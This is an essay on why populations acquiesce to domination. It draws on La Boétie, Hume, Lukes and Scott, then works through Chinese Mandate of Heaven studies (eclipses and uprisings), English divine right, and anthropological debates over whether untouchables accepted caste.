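# Historical Cases of Populations Brought to Accept Their Own Domination

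## What it means to accept one's own domination, and how to tell

Rulers have often tried to convince the people they rule that their power is right, natural, or at least permanent. Emperors and kings have claimed the backing of heaven, slaveholders have quoted scripture, and modern states have used schools and newspapers for the same purpose. Historians and political theorists disagree about how often this works. Much of the disagreement is about evidence, because people who believe in their rulers and people who only fear them can behave the same way for decades.

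In the *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote as a young man, probably around 1548, Étienne de La Boétie asked why a million people serve one man when they could undo him by ceasing to obey. He argued that a tyrant has only two eyes, two hands and one body, and draws his spies, soldiers and tax collectors from the people he oppresses.

Two centuries later, the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the First Principles of Government* that the governed are always the stronger side, so their governors "have nothing to support them but opinion". Some of this is opinion of interest, the belief that government is generally beneficial and that the present one is as good as any other people could easily set up. The rest is opinion of right, the belief that these rulers are entitled to power and these owners to their property. Hume ranked fear second to both. A ruler's own bodily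 strength reaches only a little way, and anyone who fears him beyond that distance is relying on what Hume called the "presumed opinion of others".

A ruler can therefore be safe among people who all despise him, as long as each believes the others are loyal. La Boétie wrote that lovers of liberty under the Ottoman sultan achieved nothing, however many they were, because they did not know of one another. He recalled Momus, the Greek god of mockery, who complained that the maker of man had put no window in his heart to reveal his thoughts. This problem undermines La Boétie's own remedy, "Resolve to serve no more, and you are at once freed," which works if everyone resolves at the same time, but anyone who tries it alone is likely to be seized by the tyrant's guards.

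Hume's argument shows only that a ruler needs the belief of some people, who may be few. He allowed that a sultan of Egypt might drive ordinary subjects like animals, but said the sultan had to lead his Mamluk soldiers by opinion. The few whose belief is needed are the intermediaries through whom a ruler governs, such as officials, soldiers, teachers, clergy and local notables. La Boétie called this layer "the mainspring and the secret of domination". In his account, five or six favourites have the tyrant's ear, six hundred profit under them, and six thousand more hold provinces and treasuries under the six hundred, until almost as many people gain from tyranny as would welcome liberty. He thought everyone else obeyed partly because people born into subjection take it for their natural condition, and partly because of religious awe and amusement. In his telling, Cyrus of Persia pacified the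 rebellious city of Sardis by opening brothels, taverns and public games there, and never had to use force against it again.

### Four reasons for quiet

Domination is being subject to a power that one cannot check or leave without undue hardship. It does not require cruelty. La Boétie objected to having any master because nobody can be sure of a master's kindness when he can turn cruel whenever he likes. Acquiescence means not resisting domination, whatever the reason. Belief management is the systematic shaping of what the ruled think is true, right, desirable or possible. Its usual aim is to create a legitimating belief, one that makes the ruler's power seem rightful.

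People can acquiesce even when no one has succeeded in managing their beliefs. The sociologist Charles Tilly listed seven answers to why subordinates comply, the last of which is "All of the above"; Steven Lukes (2005) reprints the list in *Power*. Anyone reading the evidence needs to distinguish four explanations. People may believe that the social order is just, believe that it cannot be changed, oppose it but hide their opposition, or get enough from the arrangement to leave it alone.

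Suppose that four tenants each carry a third of their grain to a landlord's barn every autumn, take off their hats and go home. Nobody has refused in thirty years. The landlord's ledger shows four identical entries, but the tenants see the payment differently. Amir thinks the landlord's family has earned its share because the landlord's grandfather drained the valley. Bela sees the share as unavoidable, like hail. Chanda calls the landlord a thief, but only at her own table with the door shut. Dov has calculated that the landlord's seed loans in bad years and protection from bandits are worth about a third of the grain.

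The tenants behave differently from one another only when something changes. If the guards leave, Chanda stops paying that night, while Amir keeps paying. Bela may continue until she hears that tenants in the next valley have stopped without being punished. Dov weighs his gains and losses again when the landlord stops lending seed. Chanda's conduct at the barn is what the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification, misstating one's wishes in public because of social or political pressure. A real person can hold two or three of the four tenants' attitudes at once. As Lukes points out, someone can consent to a power and still resent the way its holder uses it.

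### Lukes's third dimension of power

American political scientists of the 1950s and 1960s tended to measure power by looking at who won. Robert Dahl counted whose proposals succeeded and whose failed in New Haven's decisions on urban renewal, schools and party nominations. Different groups won on different issues, so he concluded that no single elite ran the city. Lukes calls this the one-dimensional view. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz answered that the powerful also decide which disputes get a hearing, so counting defeats misses complaints that never reach the council. In this two-dimensional view, Bachrach and Baratz still presumed that people agreed if an observer could find no grievance, open or covert.

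Lukes thought this presumption ruled out the most effective power of all. In his three-dimensional view, first published in 1974, the powerful may also keep grievances from forming, by shaping people's "perceptions, cognitions and preferences". People subject to such power accept their place because they see it as natural, believe God ordained it, or can imagine no other. Lukes allows that institutions can have this effect without anyone intending it, and even by doing nothing.

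Lukes acknowledges that a researcher making this kind of claim has to show that people would otherwise have thought or acted differently, and identify the means by which power prevented it. The first is easy to show in an open conflict, because the losers said they wanted something else, but harder when there was no conflict. Nor can the researcher cite custom as the means. Lukes quotes the sociologist Barrington Moore, who observed that every generation has to learn its values anew, and that those who teach them have used bribes, beatings, prison and newspapers to do so.

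Lukes's chief example is Matthew Crenson's 1971 study of air pollution. Gary and East Chicago, neighbouring steel cities in Indiana, had equally dirty air and similar populations in the 1940s. East Chicago acted to clean its air in 1949, but Gary did not do so until 1962. US Steel had built Gary and dominated it, and a strong party organisation ran the city's politics, whereas East Chicago had several steel companies and no such organisation. US Steel hardly had to intervene. One campaigner remembered executives who would agree that the pollution was terrible and then do nothing for or against cleaning it up. Crenson also interviewed political leaders in 51 cities and found that air pollution tended to make less headway as a political issue where industry had a reputation for power.

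This is good evidence that Gary's residents would have had clean air sooner under other circumstances. It is much weaker evidence that they came to think smoke was acceptable, since they may have feared for their jobs or thought that asking was pointless. Lukes himself places the study on the border between the two-dimensional and three-dimensional views. The cities also differed in both their employers and their parties, so the comparison alone cannot show how much each contributed.

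### Scott's objection

The political scientist James Scott did fieldwork from 1978 to 1980 in a Malaysian rice village of about seventy households, which he called Sedaka. His book *Weapons of the Weak* disputes the idea that the poor accept the beliefs of the rich. Sedaka's poor had tried to stop the combine-harvesters and failed, and afterwards they said that protesting made no difference. Scott thought this was a realistic assessment. He insisted that people who resign themselves to what seems inevitable do not necessarily consider it legitimate, even if their resignation produces daily compliance just as well. Open revolt is also a poor measure of discontent. Scott's article *Everyday Forms of Peasant Resistance* argues that the most common opposition consists of things like foot-dragging, pilfering, feigned ignorance and flight.

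His later book, *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990), extended the argument to slavery, serfdom, untouchability and prisons. Scott distinguished the public transcript, the deference that subordinates perform in front of their superiors, from the hidden transcript, what they say and do out of their superiors' sight. He also distinguished two versions of false consciousness, the Marxist term for people's misunderstanding of their own position. In the thick version, subordinates consent to their subordination because they believe in the values that justify it, while in the thin version they are only resigned to it, because they believe it is natural and unavoidable.

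He rejected the thick version for slavery, serfdom and untouchability, and was almost as critical of the thin one. He argued that subordinate people imagine the social order reversed and act on that idea when they can. Slave and peasant uprisings have been fairly frequent and have nearly always failed, so if the rebels misjudged their situation, they were too hopeful. He made exceptions for people with a real prospect of rising into the upper group, and for places such as thought-reform camps, where the authorities leave inmates nowhere to talk freely.

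Lukes replies that Scott chose cases that favoured his argument. They combine open coercion with private spaces such as slave quarters, conditions in which people would be expected to feign acceptance. Where coercion is mild or hard to see, people have less reason to pretend, and belief becomes a more plausible explanation for their obedience. Lukes also finds the method circular, because when no private record survives, Scott treats obedience as tactical by default, which assumes the answer. Pretence and belief may also coexist, since a person can half believe the part they act and come to believe it more fully over time.

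Scott's material shows that public deference is almost worthless as evidence of belief, but it cannot show that people didn't believe, especially in societies unlike the ones he studied. The word "false" also fits the thin version of false consciousness poorly in a place like Sedaka, where the villagers who thought they could not stop the combine harvesters had tried and failed. Resignation counts as successful management of people's beliefs only where change was possible and somebody had hidden that from them.

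### Saying what people want without condescension

Nelson Polsby, one of Dahl's allies, objected in 1963 to outsiders claiming that a contented population has been misled. If analysts may assign a class its "real" interests, he argued, they can accuse it of false consciousness whenever it disagrees with them, and no observation could prove them wrong. Colin Hay later mocked the enlightened academic who looks down from an ivory tower on dupes who cannot see what is good for them. The worry has a historical basis, since Lukes grants that Marxist party secretaries claimed for decades to know the workers' interests better than the workers did.

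Lukes sensibly asks what somebody did to these people before asking what they ought to want. He attributes false consciousness to a power to mislead through censorship, disinformation or teaching that presents a convention as a fact of nature. Whether a government censored the press is a matter of record, which can be checked without a theory of the good life. The ruled themselves show what they want when they choose under "relative autonomy", out of reach of the power in question. It was easy to suppose that people in Gary would prefer not to be poisoned if they had the facts and no jobs were at stake.

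Taking consent at face value is not neutral either. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum asks how much weight to give a woman's praise of modesty and self-denial when she has no property rights, no schooling and no right of divorce, and will very likely be beaten if she looks for work. She may be hiding her view, or she may have an adaptive preference, one shaped by the few options she has had, and we cannot tell which from her words alone.

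One objection remains. The sociologist Ted Benton pointed out that the observer still decides which conditions count as autonomous, and that once the first ruler is gone, a third party may be persuading people instead. Lukes partly concedes this when he makes "real interests" depend on what the researcher is trying to explain. The defensible claim is therefore only that people hold a belief because someone shut out the alternatives, and that many would drop it if they could hear and try them. This claim is better than the kind Polsby attacked because it can be proved wrong.

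### Evidence that separates the explanations

Private speech is the most direct source. Diaries, songs, jokes and conversations among people who trust one another would expose Chanda at once, and they might show Bela grumbling without any plan to act. But people may also put on bravado in private because their friends expect it. Jokes and folktales need interpreting, so the interpreter's assumptions can again shape the conclusion. Silence is weak evidence of acceptance where informers sit in the taverns.

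Anonymous surveys reach more people, provided that respondents trust the anonymity. List experiments are designed for people who don't. Researchers divide respondents at random into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group sees four harmless statements, and the other sees the same four plus "I support the government". If the first group averages 2.0 and the second 2.6, the difference of 0.6 implies that about 60 per cent support the government. If 85 per cent say they do when asked directly, some 25 points of that support look like preference falsification. The method gives estimates only for groups, needs large samples, and reveals the views of any respondent who agrees with all five statements. It also doesn't show why people sincerely support the government.

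A natural experiment can help show whether rulers produced a belief, which neither eavesdropping nor a survey can show by itself. In such an experiment, chance or geography, rather than choice, decides who is exposed to something. For example, if hills block a state broadcaster's signal from some villages that were otherwise like their neighbours, a later difference in opinion probably comes from the broadcasts. However, the method usually captures only one channel of influence over a few years, and people without the signal have still been to the same schools. Crenson's comparison of two cities is a looser version of the method, since chance did not determine which steel companies each city had.

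How people act when fear lifts is another kind of evidence. Lukes takes the idea from Antonio Gramsci, the Italian Marxist whose theory of hegemony describes rule by consent with force in reserve. Gramsci thought that a group's own view of the world shows in flashes, when the group acts independently, and that a church keeps its faithful only by tireless repetition. He noted that the Church suffered incalculable losses when the French Revolution broke the contact between clergy and people. Lukes adds the example of the Czechs in 1968, when the communist state relaxed its controls. He calls such evidence instructive but not conclusive, and the French case supports his caution, because the revolutionaries removed the Church's pressure but applied their own. Protest crowds are also hard to interpret, because they may include both lifelong opponents and people who were loyal until last week.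 In Kuran's threshold model, many people join only once enough others have.

Loyalty that outlasts the ruler is also informative, since fear of him can no longer explain it. La Boétie, citing Tacitus, writes with disgust that the Roman people mourned Nero, thinking of the games and festivals.

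## The Mandate of Heaven and the divine right of kings

Around 1046 BC the kings of Zhou brought an army from the west of what is now China and overthrew the Shang dynasty. They then had to govern people whose families had served Shang kings for centuries, and loyalty to the fallen ruler made this difficult. The Zhou explained their conquest by the doctrine of the Mandate of Heaven, which held that Heaven, the highest power in their religion, grants the right to rule to a virtuous house and withdraws it from a wicked one. In their own account, they had only carried out Heaven's judgment on the Shang.

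The people the Zhou had defeated were an early audience for this doctrine. In Kern and Meyer's edited volume (2017) on the *Book of Documents*, a collection of speeches by ancient kings and ministers, Joachim Gentz examines how Zhou kings addressed the enemies they had just subdued. An ode in Legge's translation of *The Book of Poetry* describes Shang nobles pouring libations at Zhou ceremonies while wearing the caps of their old rank. The poet also reminds the Zhou that the Shang kings had God's favor until they lost the support of the people.

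The Zhou had justified their own rebellion, so they could hardly teach that rebellion was always wrong. In the *Great Declaration*, a speech available in English on the Chinese Text Project, King Wu of Zhou tells his troops, "What the people desire, Heaven will be found to give effect to." Scholars dispute the age of the surviving text, but the philosopher Mencius was making a similar argument in the fourth century BC. In *Mencius*, a book of his conversations, a king asks him whether a subject may kill his ruler, as King Wu's attack on the last Shang king seemed to imply. Mencius replies that a man who destroys benevolence and righteousness is only a "solitary man", which implies that a tyrant has already stopped being king when his subjects rise against him. He says he has heard that King Wu executed such a man, but not that he murdered a sovereign.

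Mencius applied this judgement to one king overthrowing another, not to rebellion by ordinary subjects. Elsewhere in *Mencius* he reserves the removal of a bad ruler for ministers of the ruler's own family and expects other ministers to resign. No court or assembly decided when a ruler had lost the mandate. In practice, people accepted a rebel's claim to it if he founded a dynasty and regarded him as a bandit if he failed. Zhu Yuanzhang, a peasant rebel who founded the Ming dynasty in 1368, saw the danger of this doctrine once he was emperor. In 1394 his scholars issued an edition of *Mencius* without 85 of its passages, including the one that ranks the people above the ruler.

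### Signs from Heaven

People looked to nature for signs of whether Heaven approved of their rulers. In a speech in Legge's *The Mandate of Heaven, Selection from the Shu Jing*, a minister says that the early kings of the Xia, the dynasty before the Shang, were virtuous and suffered no calamities. He says that when their descendants were not virtuous, Heaven sent disasters and then a conqueror.

*Eclipses and the Memory of Revolutions* (Miao, Ponticelli and Shao, 2023) describes how such ideas reached villages under the Qing dynasty (1644 to 1912). A solar eclipse was the gravest warning, because the sun stood for the emperor. Candidates for the civil service examinations found this interpretation throughout the Confucian books they memorised. More than 5 per cent of the population studied for the examinations, and even those who failed had the standing to explain an eclipse to neighbours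 who could not read.

Emperors took the warnings seriously, or at least acted as if they did. After an eclipse in the second century BC, Emperor Wen of the Han dynasty declared that it showed how great his sins were, and later emperors followed his example with edicts of self-blame. They often also cut local taxes, pardoned minor offenders, or let people bring petitions to the capital. The Qing court kept astronomy within a hereditary bureau whose members knew what causes an eclipse. Yet the court did not try to correct the popular belief that eclipses were warnings from Heaven, and it required officials to take part in a ritual to "save the sun". It had a reason to preserve this belief, which implied that Heaven had chosen the emperor.

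The doctrine therefore gave subjects a standard for criticising an emperor, since he claimed the throne on the ground that he cared for them. Scott argues more generally in *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* that a ruling group that justifies its power by the good it does gives its subjects the terms in which to criticise it. Food riots of the 1740s and 1750s fit this pattern. In *清代前期食糧暴動の行動論理*, a study of the rioters' reasoning, the historian Horichi (堀地) finds that crowds who pressed officials to sell state grain cheaply did not treat the state as an enemy, but believed that it owed them relief. The ringleaders included minor degree-holders, men with a foothold in the examination system.

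### Crop failure, eclipses and tremors

Economists have used Qing records to test whether these beliefs changed what people did. In *Can cultural norms reduce conflicts?*, Kung and Ma (2014) examined whether Confucian norms, which stress subordination and peace, made peasants less likely to rebel when crops failed between about 1651 and 1910. They measured the strength of these norms in each county by its number of Confucian temples and "chaste women", such as widows whom the state honoured for refusing to remarry. Crop failure led to rebellion everywhere, but significantly less so in counties with stronger Confucian norms.

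Miao and colleagues looked at what happened when the same teaching counted against the emperor. A solar eclipse is total only along a narrow strip of the earth's surface, and neither the government nor the weather affects where that strip falls. They matched the paths of past eclipses, taken from NASA, with 1,956 uprisings recorded between 1647 and 1911 in the eighteen provinces of China proper. They compared counties inside an eclipse's path with others in the same province and year, allowing for each county's usual level of unrest.

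A total eclipse raised the chance of an uprising in a county that year by 15 to 18 percentage points. In ordinary years the chance was about 0.45 per cent, or one county in 220, so the eclipse raised it more than thirtyfold, to roughly one in six. In a 2021 draft, Miao and colleagues understated this by calling such counties "about 17.5 percent more likely" to rebel, which taken literally would be a rise from 0.45 to 0.53 per cent.

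They found no unusual number of new uprisings in the three years before or after an eclipse year, and no tendency for eclipses to coincide with droughts, floods, earthquakes or famines. The result held when they excluded the years of the Taiping rebellion, the enormous civil war of the 1850s and 1860s. The effect was larger in counties that had seen an earlier total eclipse, where people may already have learned what one was supposed to mean.

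An effect this large calls for some caution. The county chroniclers had studied the same Confucian books, so they may have been readier to record a small riot in an eclipse year, or to date one to it. Miao and colleagues argue that the chroniclers were independent and that officials who hid revolts risked dismissal. This answers the concern that revolts went unrecorded, but not the concern that eclipses influenced what the chroniclers wrote down. Yearly records also cannot show whether an uprising began before or after the eclipse. People just outside the path saw most of the sun disappear, so it is a little surprising that they behaved so differently from people just inside it.

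Earthquakes are harder to use as evidence, because they destroy houses and grain as well as damaging rulers' reputations. Epidemics, whose effect on civil conflict Su, Cao and Wu (2022) study in *Epidemics, Civil Societies, and Conflicts in Imperial China*, present the same difficulty, because they also damage health and livelihoods. In *Shaking Legitimacy*, Bai (2023) addressed the problem by studying only tremors that people could feel but that were too weak to damage anything. Even these led to more conflict. The abstract of an earlier draft, which the blogger himaginary (2021) quotes in *揺らぐ正当性*, reports 25.5 per cent more conflicts between citizens and government over the next 25 years. Unlike the eclipse estimate, this figure is a proportional rise. The method does not fully rule out the effects of material harm, because a tremor that is harmless in one county may come from an earthquake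 that ruined another, and refugees or high grain prices can cross a county border.

Hunger could drive people to revolt whatever they believed about the Mandate of Heaven. Jia (2011), in *Weather Shocks, Sweet Potatoes and Peasant Revolts in Historical China*, found that droughts between 1470 and 1900 raised peasant revolts by about 10 per cent, and that the effect shrank as farmers adopted the sweet potato. A new crop could therefore reduce unrest without changing anyone's view of the emperor. But hunger and omens may also have combined to cause unrest. Sun and Li (2024), in *The Celestial Empire*, used records covering more than two thousand years and found that bad weather led to considerably more civil conflict when a total eclipse occurred. Miao and colleagues looked for a similar combined effect in Qing counties, and their estimate was in the same direction but too imprecise to settle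 the matter.

### Belief, or a stronger state?

The studies suggest that Confucian teaching made people slower to revolt over an ordinary bad harvest, but also made solar eclipses a shared occasion for revolt.

The first of these effects may have another explanation. The government honoured chaste widows, and Confucian temples usually stood beside government schools, so both of Kung and Ma's measures may reflect how firmly officials controlled a county rather than its norms. Causation could also run the other way if restive counties were less willing to build temples. Kung and Ma tried to address these problems by predicting each county's norms from the number of Confucian sages who came from it between 500 BC and AD 550. This works only if the sages had no effect on Qing rebellions except through norms. But a county that was producing scholars a thousand years earlier may also have had better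 land, better roads and richer families who could feed the poor in a bad year.

In *民间信仰与国家治理*, Wang (王), Liu (刘) and colleagues found that under the Ming and Qing, places with more shrines of popular religion had less local unrest. They attributed this partly to stronger identification with the state and partly to public goods that the shrines' supporters provided.

In the eclipse study, Miao and colleagues found that the effect of an eclipse on rebellion was about 50 per cent larger in counties with a Confucian temple. If temples mattered only because they marked strong local government, those counties should have rebelled less after an eclipse too. A shared belief about Heaven would produce the larger effect, but so might a larger supply of educated malcontents, since failed examination candidates often led uprisings.

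In Bai's earlier draft, Confucian academies and disaster relief both weakened the effect of an earthquake, but military garrisons did not. The finding on garrisons counts against the idea that force explains everything, although governments tend to station soldiers where they already expect trouble. The finding on academies is hard to reconcile with the view that more Confucian teaching always meant a stronger reaction to omens. Academies trained men who hoped for office under the dynasty, which may have given them a reason to explain omens away. None of these studies tests that possibility directly.

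It is also uncertain how many of the rebels believed in the signs. Miao and colleagues borrow the idea from game theory that even a random event can coordinate people if everyone can see it and knows what it is supposed to mean. A farmer who hates the local magistrate and thinks an eclipse is only the moon passing by still has good reason to revolt if he expects the rest of the village to do so. Hume had noticed that a ruler's power can rest on what each subject presumes the others think, and an eclipse could turn that presumption against the emperor within minutes.

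Bai's draft supports this reading, because the effect of tremors was much larger in regions with many ethnic and language groups, where people would otherwise have found it hard to act together. The timing is less clear. The extra uprisings began in the year of the eclipse, as one would expect if people were seizing an opportunity, but a 25-year effect of tremors looks more like a lasting loss of respect.

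Confucian teaching had a limited calming effect. Rowe (2014), in *Violence in Ming-Qing China*, judges that late imperial China was probably as violent as any society in history, even though its educated class prized harmony. Surviving rebel slogans are mostly about land and taxes. Li Zicheng's rebels, who brought down the Ming in 1644, called for equal landholding and an end to the taxes and debts of the poor.

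A court that promoted loyalty could also end up giving people a way to honour rebels. In 1775 the Qing published a book honouring some 1,600 officials who had died resisting the Qing conquest more than a century before. The Qing were Manchus ruling a Chinese majority, and they hoped to encourage loyalty to whoever held the throne. Because the government had approved these martyrs, people could safely build temples to them, and according to Miao and colleagues, worshippers came to honour other anti-Qing rebels there too. Counties with more uprisings in earlier centuries had more protests in the dynasty's last decade, and the link was stronger in counties with these temples.

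By then the dynasty had also offended the scholars who explained the Mandate of Heaven to everyone else. In 1905 it abolished the civil service examinations, which had been the main route to office for over a millennium. Miao and colleagues confirm an earlier finding by Ying Bai and Ruixue Jia that there was more protest afterwards in areas with more examination places per head. In Hume's terms, the local elite had lost its opinion of interest. The last emperor abdicated in February 1912, and the victors set up a republic rather than a new dynasty.

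### A king only God could judge

European kings also claimed that their power came from God, but under the theory of divine right they answered to God alone, so their subjects had no grounds on which to judge their right to rule. The theory allowed subjects to refuse an order that broke God's law if they accepted the punishment, but never to resist the king.

After Catholic earls in the north rebelled against Elizabeth I in 1569, the Church of England issued the *Homily against Disobedience and Wilful Rebellion*, a six-part sermon for clergy to read to their congregations. The law fined anyone who stayed away from church. The *Homily* called Lucifer the first rebel and concluded that "a rebel is worse than the worst prince". Letting subjects decide which princes deserved obedience, it said, was "as though the foot must judge of the head". It taught that God sent wicked princes to punish a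 wicked people, who ought to repent and pray. The religious defence of caste likewise held that people deserved their suffering.

This is close to the opposite of what Mencius taught. English preachers, too, took plagues and comets as messages from an angry God, but they usually blamed the sins of the nation. An English farmer therefore learned to see a comet as a warning to mend his own life, while a Chinese farmer saw it as a sign about the emperor.

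James VI of Scotland, who became James I of England in 1603, was tutored by George Buchanan, who held that a people may depose a tyrant. James argued against this view in *The True Law of Free Monarchies* (1598), where he compared the king to a father and to the head of a body. He wrote that the subjects of a bad king might flee from his fury, but could resist only "by sobs and tears to God". He granted that a king makes a promise to his people at his coronation, but argued that only God could judge whether the king had kept it.

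Sir Robert Filmer based the divine right of kings on Genesis in *Patriarcha*, published in 1680, long after his death. He argued that God gave Adam authority over his children and that kings hold the same fatherly power. Since children do not choose their father, Filmer reasoned, a king's authority does not depend on his subjects' consent, and they cannot end it by withdrawing that consent.

People who accepted the divine right of kings could still rebel if they claimed to be saving the king from his advisers. The northern rebels of 1536 swore loyalty to Henry VIII while demanding that he dismiss his low-born councillors. In 1642 Parliament raised an army against Charles I in the name of "King and Parliament". Scott describes Russian peasants who defied officials, saying the tsar must secretly be on their side. He points out that this was also the safest thing for a rebel to say, which makes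 it poor evidence of what the peasants believed.

By January 1649 Charles's opponents could no longer blame his advisers. The army had expelled its opponents from the House of Commons, and the remaining members set up a court to try the king for making war on his own people. The prosecutors said the nation had trusted him with a limited power to govern by its laws. Charles refused to plead and asked by what lawful authority they had brought him there. Under the doctrine of divine right they had none, because no earthly court stood above a king. His judges relied instead on the law, the idea of a bargain between king and people, and the Bible, where army preachers had found that only a killer's blood can cleanse a land of the blood he has shed. Of the 135 commissioners named to the court, 59 signed the death warrant.

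Divine right provided no test for a bad king, which may have made the English break more radical. Chinese rebels could remove an emperor and keep the throne for their own leader, and they did so for two thousand years. The men who killed Charles I had to reject the theory that protected him, and within weeks they abolished the monarchy. One case cannot prove the connection, and the English restored the monarchy in 1660.

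### What ordinary subjects believed

Almost everything that survives about Heaven's mandate comes from the small minority of Chinese who could write. The English evidence is richer but does not allow a comparison like Kung and Ma's, because every parish was supposed to hear the same homily. Attendance is little evidence of belief, since people were fined for staying away. Court records include many cases of commoners cursing the monarch over a drink, some of which the historian David Cressy collects in *Dangerous Talk* (2010). These cases prove that the preaching did not convince everyone, but we cannot tell from them how many people agreed with the culprits, because magistrates heard only what a neighbour chose to report.

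The royal touch looks like better evidence of sincere belief. Kings of England and France laid hands on people with scrofula, a tuberculous swelling of the neck, which God was supposed to heal through them. Charles II touched about 90,000 people during his reign. The sick had other reasons to come, since they received a gold coin and had few other treatments. Scrofula also often subsides by itself, which would have led many to report a cure. But crowds also sought out Charles I in 1647, when he was Parliament's prisoner and could do little to reward or punish anyone. Parliament was worried enough to order a declaration against the superstition. Those people evidently thought a king was somehow sacred, although they could believe that his touch healed without believing that he could tax them as he liked.

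When Charles I was beheaded on 30 January 1649, Philip Henry, a student in the crowd, heard a groan unlike any he had heard before. Some spectators dipped handkerchiefs in the king's blood. *Eikon Basilike*, a book of his supposed last meditations, went through about 35 English editions within a year, although the government wanted it suppressed. Nobody had to fear Charles any longer, so the grief was probably real. It is less clear that the mourners had accepted the homily's teaching, because many of them had also come to hate the army that killed him.

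## Caste and untouchability in India

Hindu teaching justified a ranking within every village in which almost everyone stood above somebody, whereas English preachers and Confucian scholars had to justify one ruler's power over everybody else. A caste, or *jati*, is a group that people join by birth and marry within, and many castes have a traditional occupation. Sanskrit texts rank society in four orders, with Brahmins, the priests, at the top, followed by warriors, traders and servants. Untouchables stood below all four. Many now call themselves Dalits, meaning "crushed", and the Indian state calls them Scheduled Castes. The 2011 census counted about 201 million of them, one Indian in six.

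According to the doctrine of purity, contact with death and bodily waste pollutes people, and castes that deal with such things are permanently impure. Untouchables removed dead cattle, tanned hides, swept streets and beat the drum at funerals, and Brahmins could stay pure because others did this work. According to the doctrine of karma, a person's deeds in earlier lives determine the caste they are born into, and so the work they must do. Those who perform their caste's duty, or *dharma*, may hope for a higher birth next time. The sociologist Max Weber thought that the lowest castes did not revolt because they had fully absorbed this teaching.

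The Belgian anthropologist Robert Deliège points out in *Les intouchables en Inde* (1997) that purity explains who handled the carcasses but leaves much of untouchability unexplained. Barbers and washermen in south India also did polluting work, yet the upper castes did not treat them as untouchable. Untouchables had to go without umbrellas and call their own children "calves" when speaking to a high-caste man, though no ritual rule required either. Upper-caste villagers also let untouchables into otherwise forbidden streets when there was work to do there. A Brahmin once told the anthropologist Edward Harper that a certain caste was degraded because it ate beef. When Harper doubted this, the Brahmin called over a labourer of that caste, who said they had given up beef more than thirty years earlier. The Brahmin triumphantly reminded Harper that he had said they ate beef.

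### Did the lowest castes agree?

The French anthropologist Louis Dumont argued in *Homo Hierarchicus* (1966) that Hindus of every caste shared the values of purity and impurity, which made their society seem coherent to them. As Mosse (2019) explains in *The Modernity of Caste and the Market Economy*, Dumont ranked this religious principle above power and politics, just as the priest ranked above the king.

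Gerald Berreman, who had done fieldwork in the Himalayas, replied that Dumont had described caste as Brahmins would like it to be. When Berreman explained the theory to an untouchable, the man laughed. Berreman never found anyone who said he was getting what he deserved for having been a scoundrel in a past life, and thought such a belief would be psychologically unbearable. In a 1974 article, Joan Mencher called caste above all a system of economic exploitation. Untouchables told her they would starve if they refused to work. She added that nobody knows how often their ancestors rebelled, because they could not write and nobody else recorded their grievances.

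Kathleen Gough asked some elderly labourers of the untouchable Pallar caste where the soul goes after death. They burst out laughing, and one asked whether she had been there herself. When she repeated what Brahmins taught about rebirth, another answered that Brahmins would say anything.

Such answers are hard to reconcile with Weber's theory, but people may say what they think a sympathetic foreigner wants to hear. Michael Moffatt suspected that scholars who sided with untouchables had exaggerated how different untouchables were from everyone else. For *An Untouchable Community in South India* (Moffatt, 1979), he spent fourteen months with untouchable castes in two Tamil villages. He recognised that untouchables might play their humble part in village ritual only because the upper castes could punish them, so he looked at how they treated one another in their own streets, where the upper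 castes did not interfere. Scott later looked for dissent in the same kind of place.

According to Deliège's summary, Moffatt found that the untouchables of Endavur, a village about 80 kilometres from Madras, had five castes of their own, ranked from priests who avoided beef down to bird-catchers who ate crows. The village washermen refused to wash untouchables' clothes, so the untouchables had their own washermen. The Paraiyar, the largest untouchable caste, considered these washermen too impure to enter their houses. The Paraiyar were themselves divided into three sections, each with its own claims to rank. Moffatt called this copying of the caste system "replication". Since nobody had forced untouchables to do it, he concluded that the most oppressed Indians were often "among the truest believers in the system".

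### Copying a hierarchy without accepting one's place in it

Deliège spent a year in Valghira Manickam, a Tamil village where everyone was untouchable. In *Replication and consensus* (1992), he accepted that untouchables had castes among themselves, but denied that this proved they agreed with the caste system.

Deliège first questioned how closely Untouchables copied the caste hierarchy among themselves. Moffatt's own figures show that the supposedly lowest section of the Paraiyar made 19 of its 73 marriages with the highest section, and that brides moved in both directions. In India, families that exchange brides normally regard each other as equals. In Valghira Manickam, Pallar and Paraiyar lived apart and did not intermarry, but neither caste depended on the other or clearly ranked above it. One Pallar woman told Deliège that she never accepted water from Paraiyar, but he later saw her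 drinking a glass of water in a Paraiyar house. Moffatt relied heavily on what people told him, so he may have recorded some boasts as facts.

Even a sincere concern with purity can have more than one motive. When anthropologists asked untouchables whether they ate beef, most said no, although they did. Deliège thought they wanted to appear respectable, and other Indians understood respectability in terms of purity.

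Deliège's main objection holds even where untouchables copy the caste hierarchy exactly among themselves. A Paraiyar who refuses to eat with a leather-worker shows that he considers leather-workers inferior, but not that he considers Paraiyar inferior or thinks they deserve their treatment. Deliège found that untouchables used the ideology of caste to explain why other castes stood below them, but did not accept their own position.

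The two men disagreed less than their argument suggests, because Moffatt granted that untouchables questioned their own place, though seldom the system as a whole. Much of the dispute is about whether to call that attitude consensus. These untouchables thought their own subordination was undeserved but upheld the principle that produced it, which fits neither of Scott's versions of false consciousness.

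An origin myth that Paraiyar tell about themselves contains both attitudes. In a typical version from Deliège (1989), *Les Mythes d'origine chez les Paraiyar*, two poor brothers go looking for God, who asks them to clear away a dead cow. The elder answers *een thambi pappaan*, "my younger brother will do it". God mishears this as *een thambi paappaan*, "my younger brother is a Brahmin". From that day the younger brother is a Brahmin and the elder is a Paraiyar.

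In another version the elder brother is a devout temple priest who has never eaten beef. His younger brother persuades the priest's pregnant wife to demand some, and the priest cuts a piece from a cow that has come down from paradise. The cow dies, the younger brother hides, and the villagers drive the priest out as a beef-eater.

Deliège took the myth as a rejection of karma because the ancestor does nothing to earn his fall, as karma would require. He starts out as the elder brother, whom a younger brother in a Tamil family should obey, and falls through a misheard word or a brother's trick. The villagers also insisted that God had not wanted castes.

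Moffatt read a similar tale from Endavur differently. The eldest of four brothers is cooking beef when a piece falls out of the pot. He hides it in the ashes so nobody will think badly of his cooking, and his brothers accuse him of theft and cast him out. Moffatt took the story to mean that the gods had planned this and that the ancestor's stupidity justified his fall. But one old man said his people were innocent and knew nothing of stealing or cheating, which sounds more like a complaint about everyone else than an admission that the fall was deserved.

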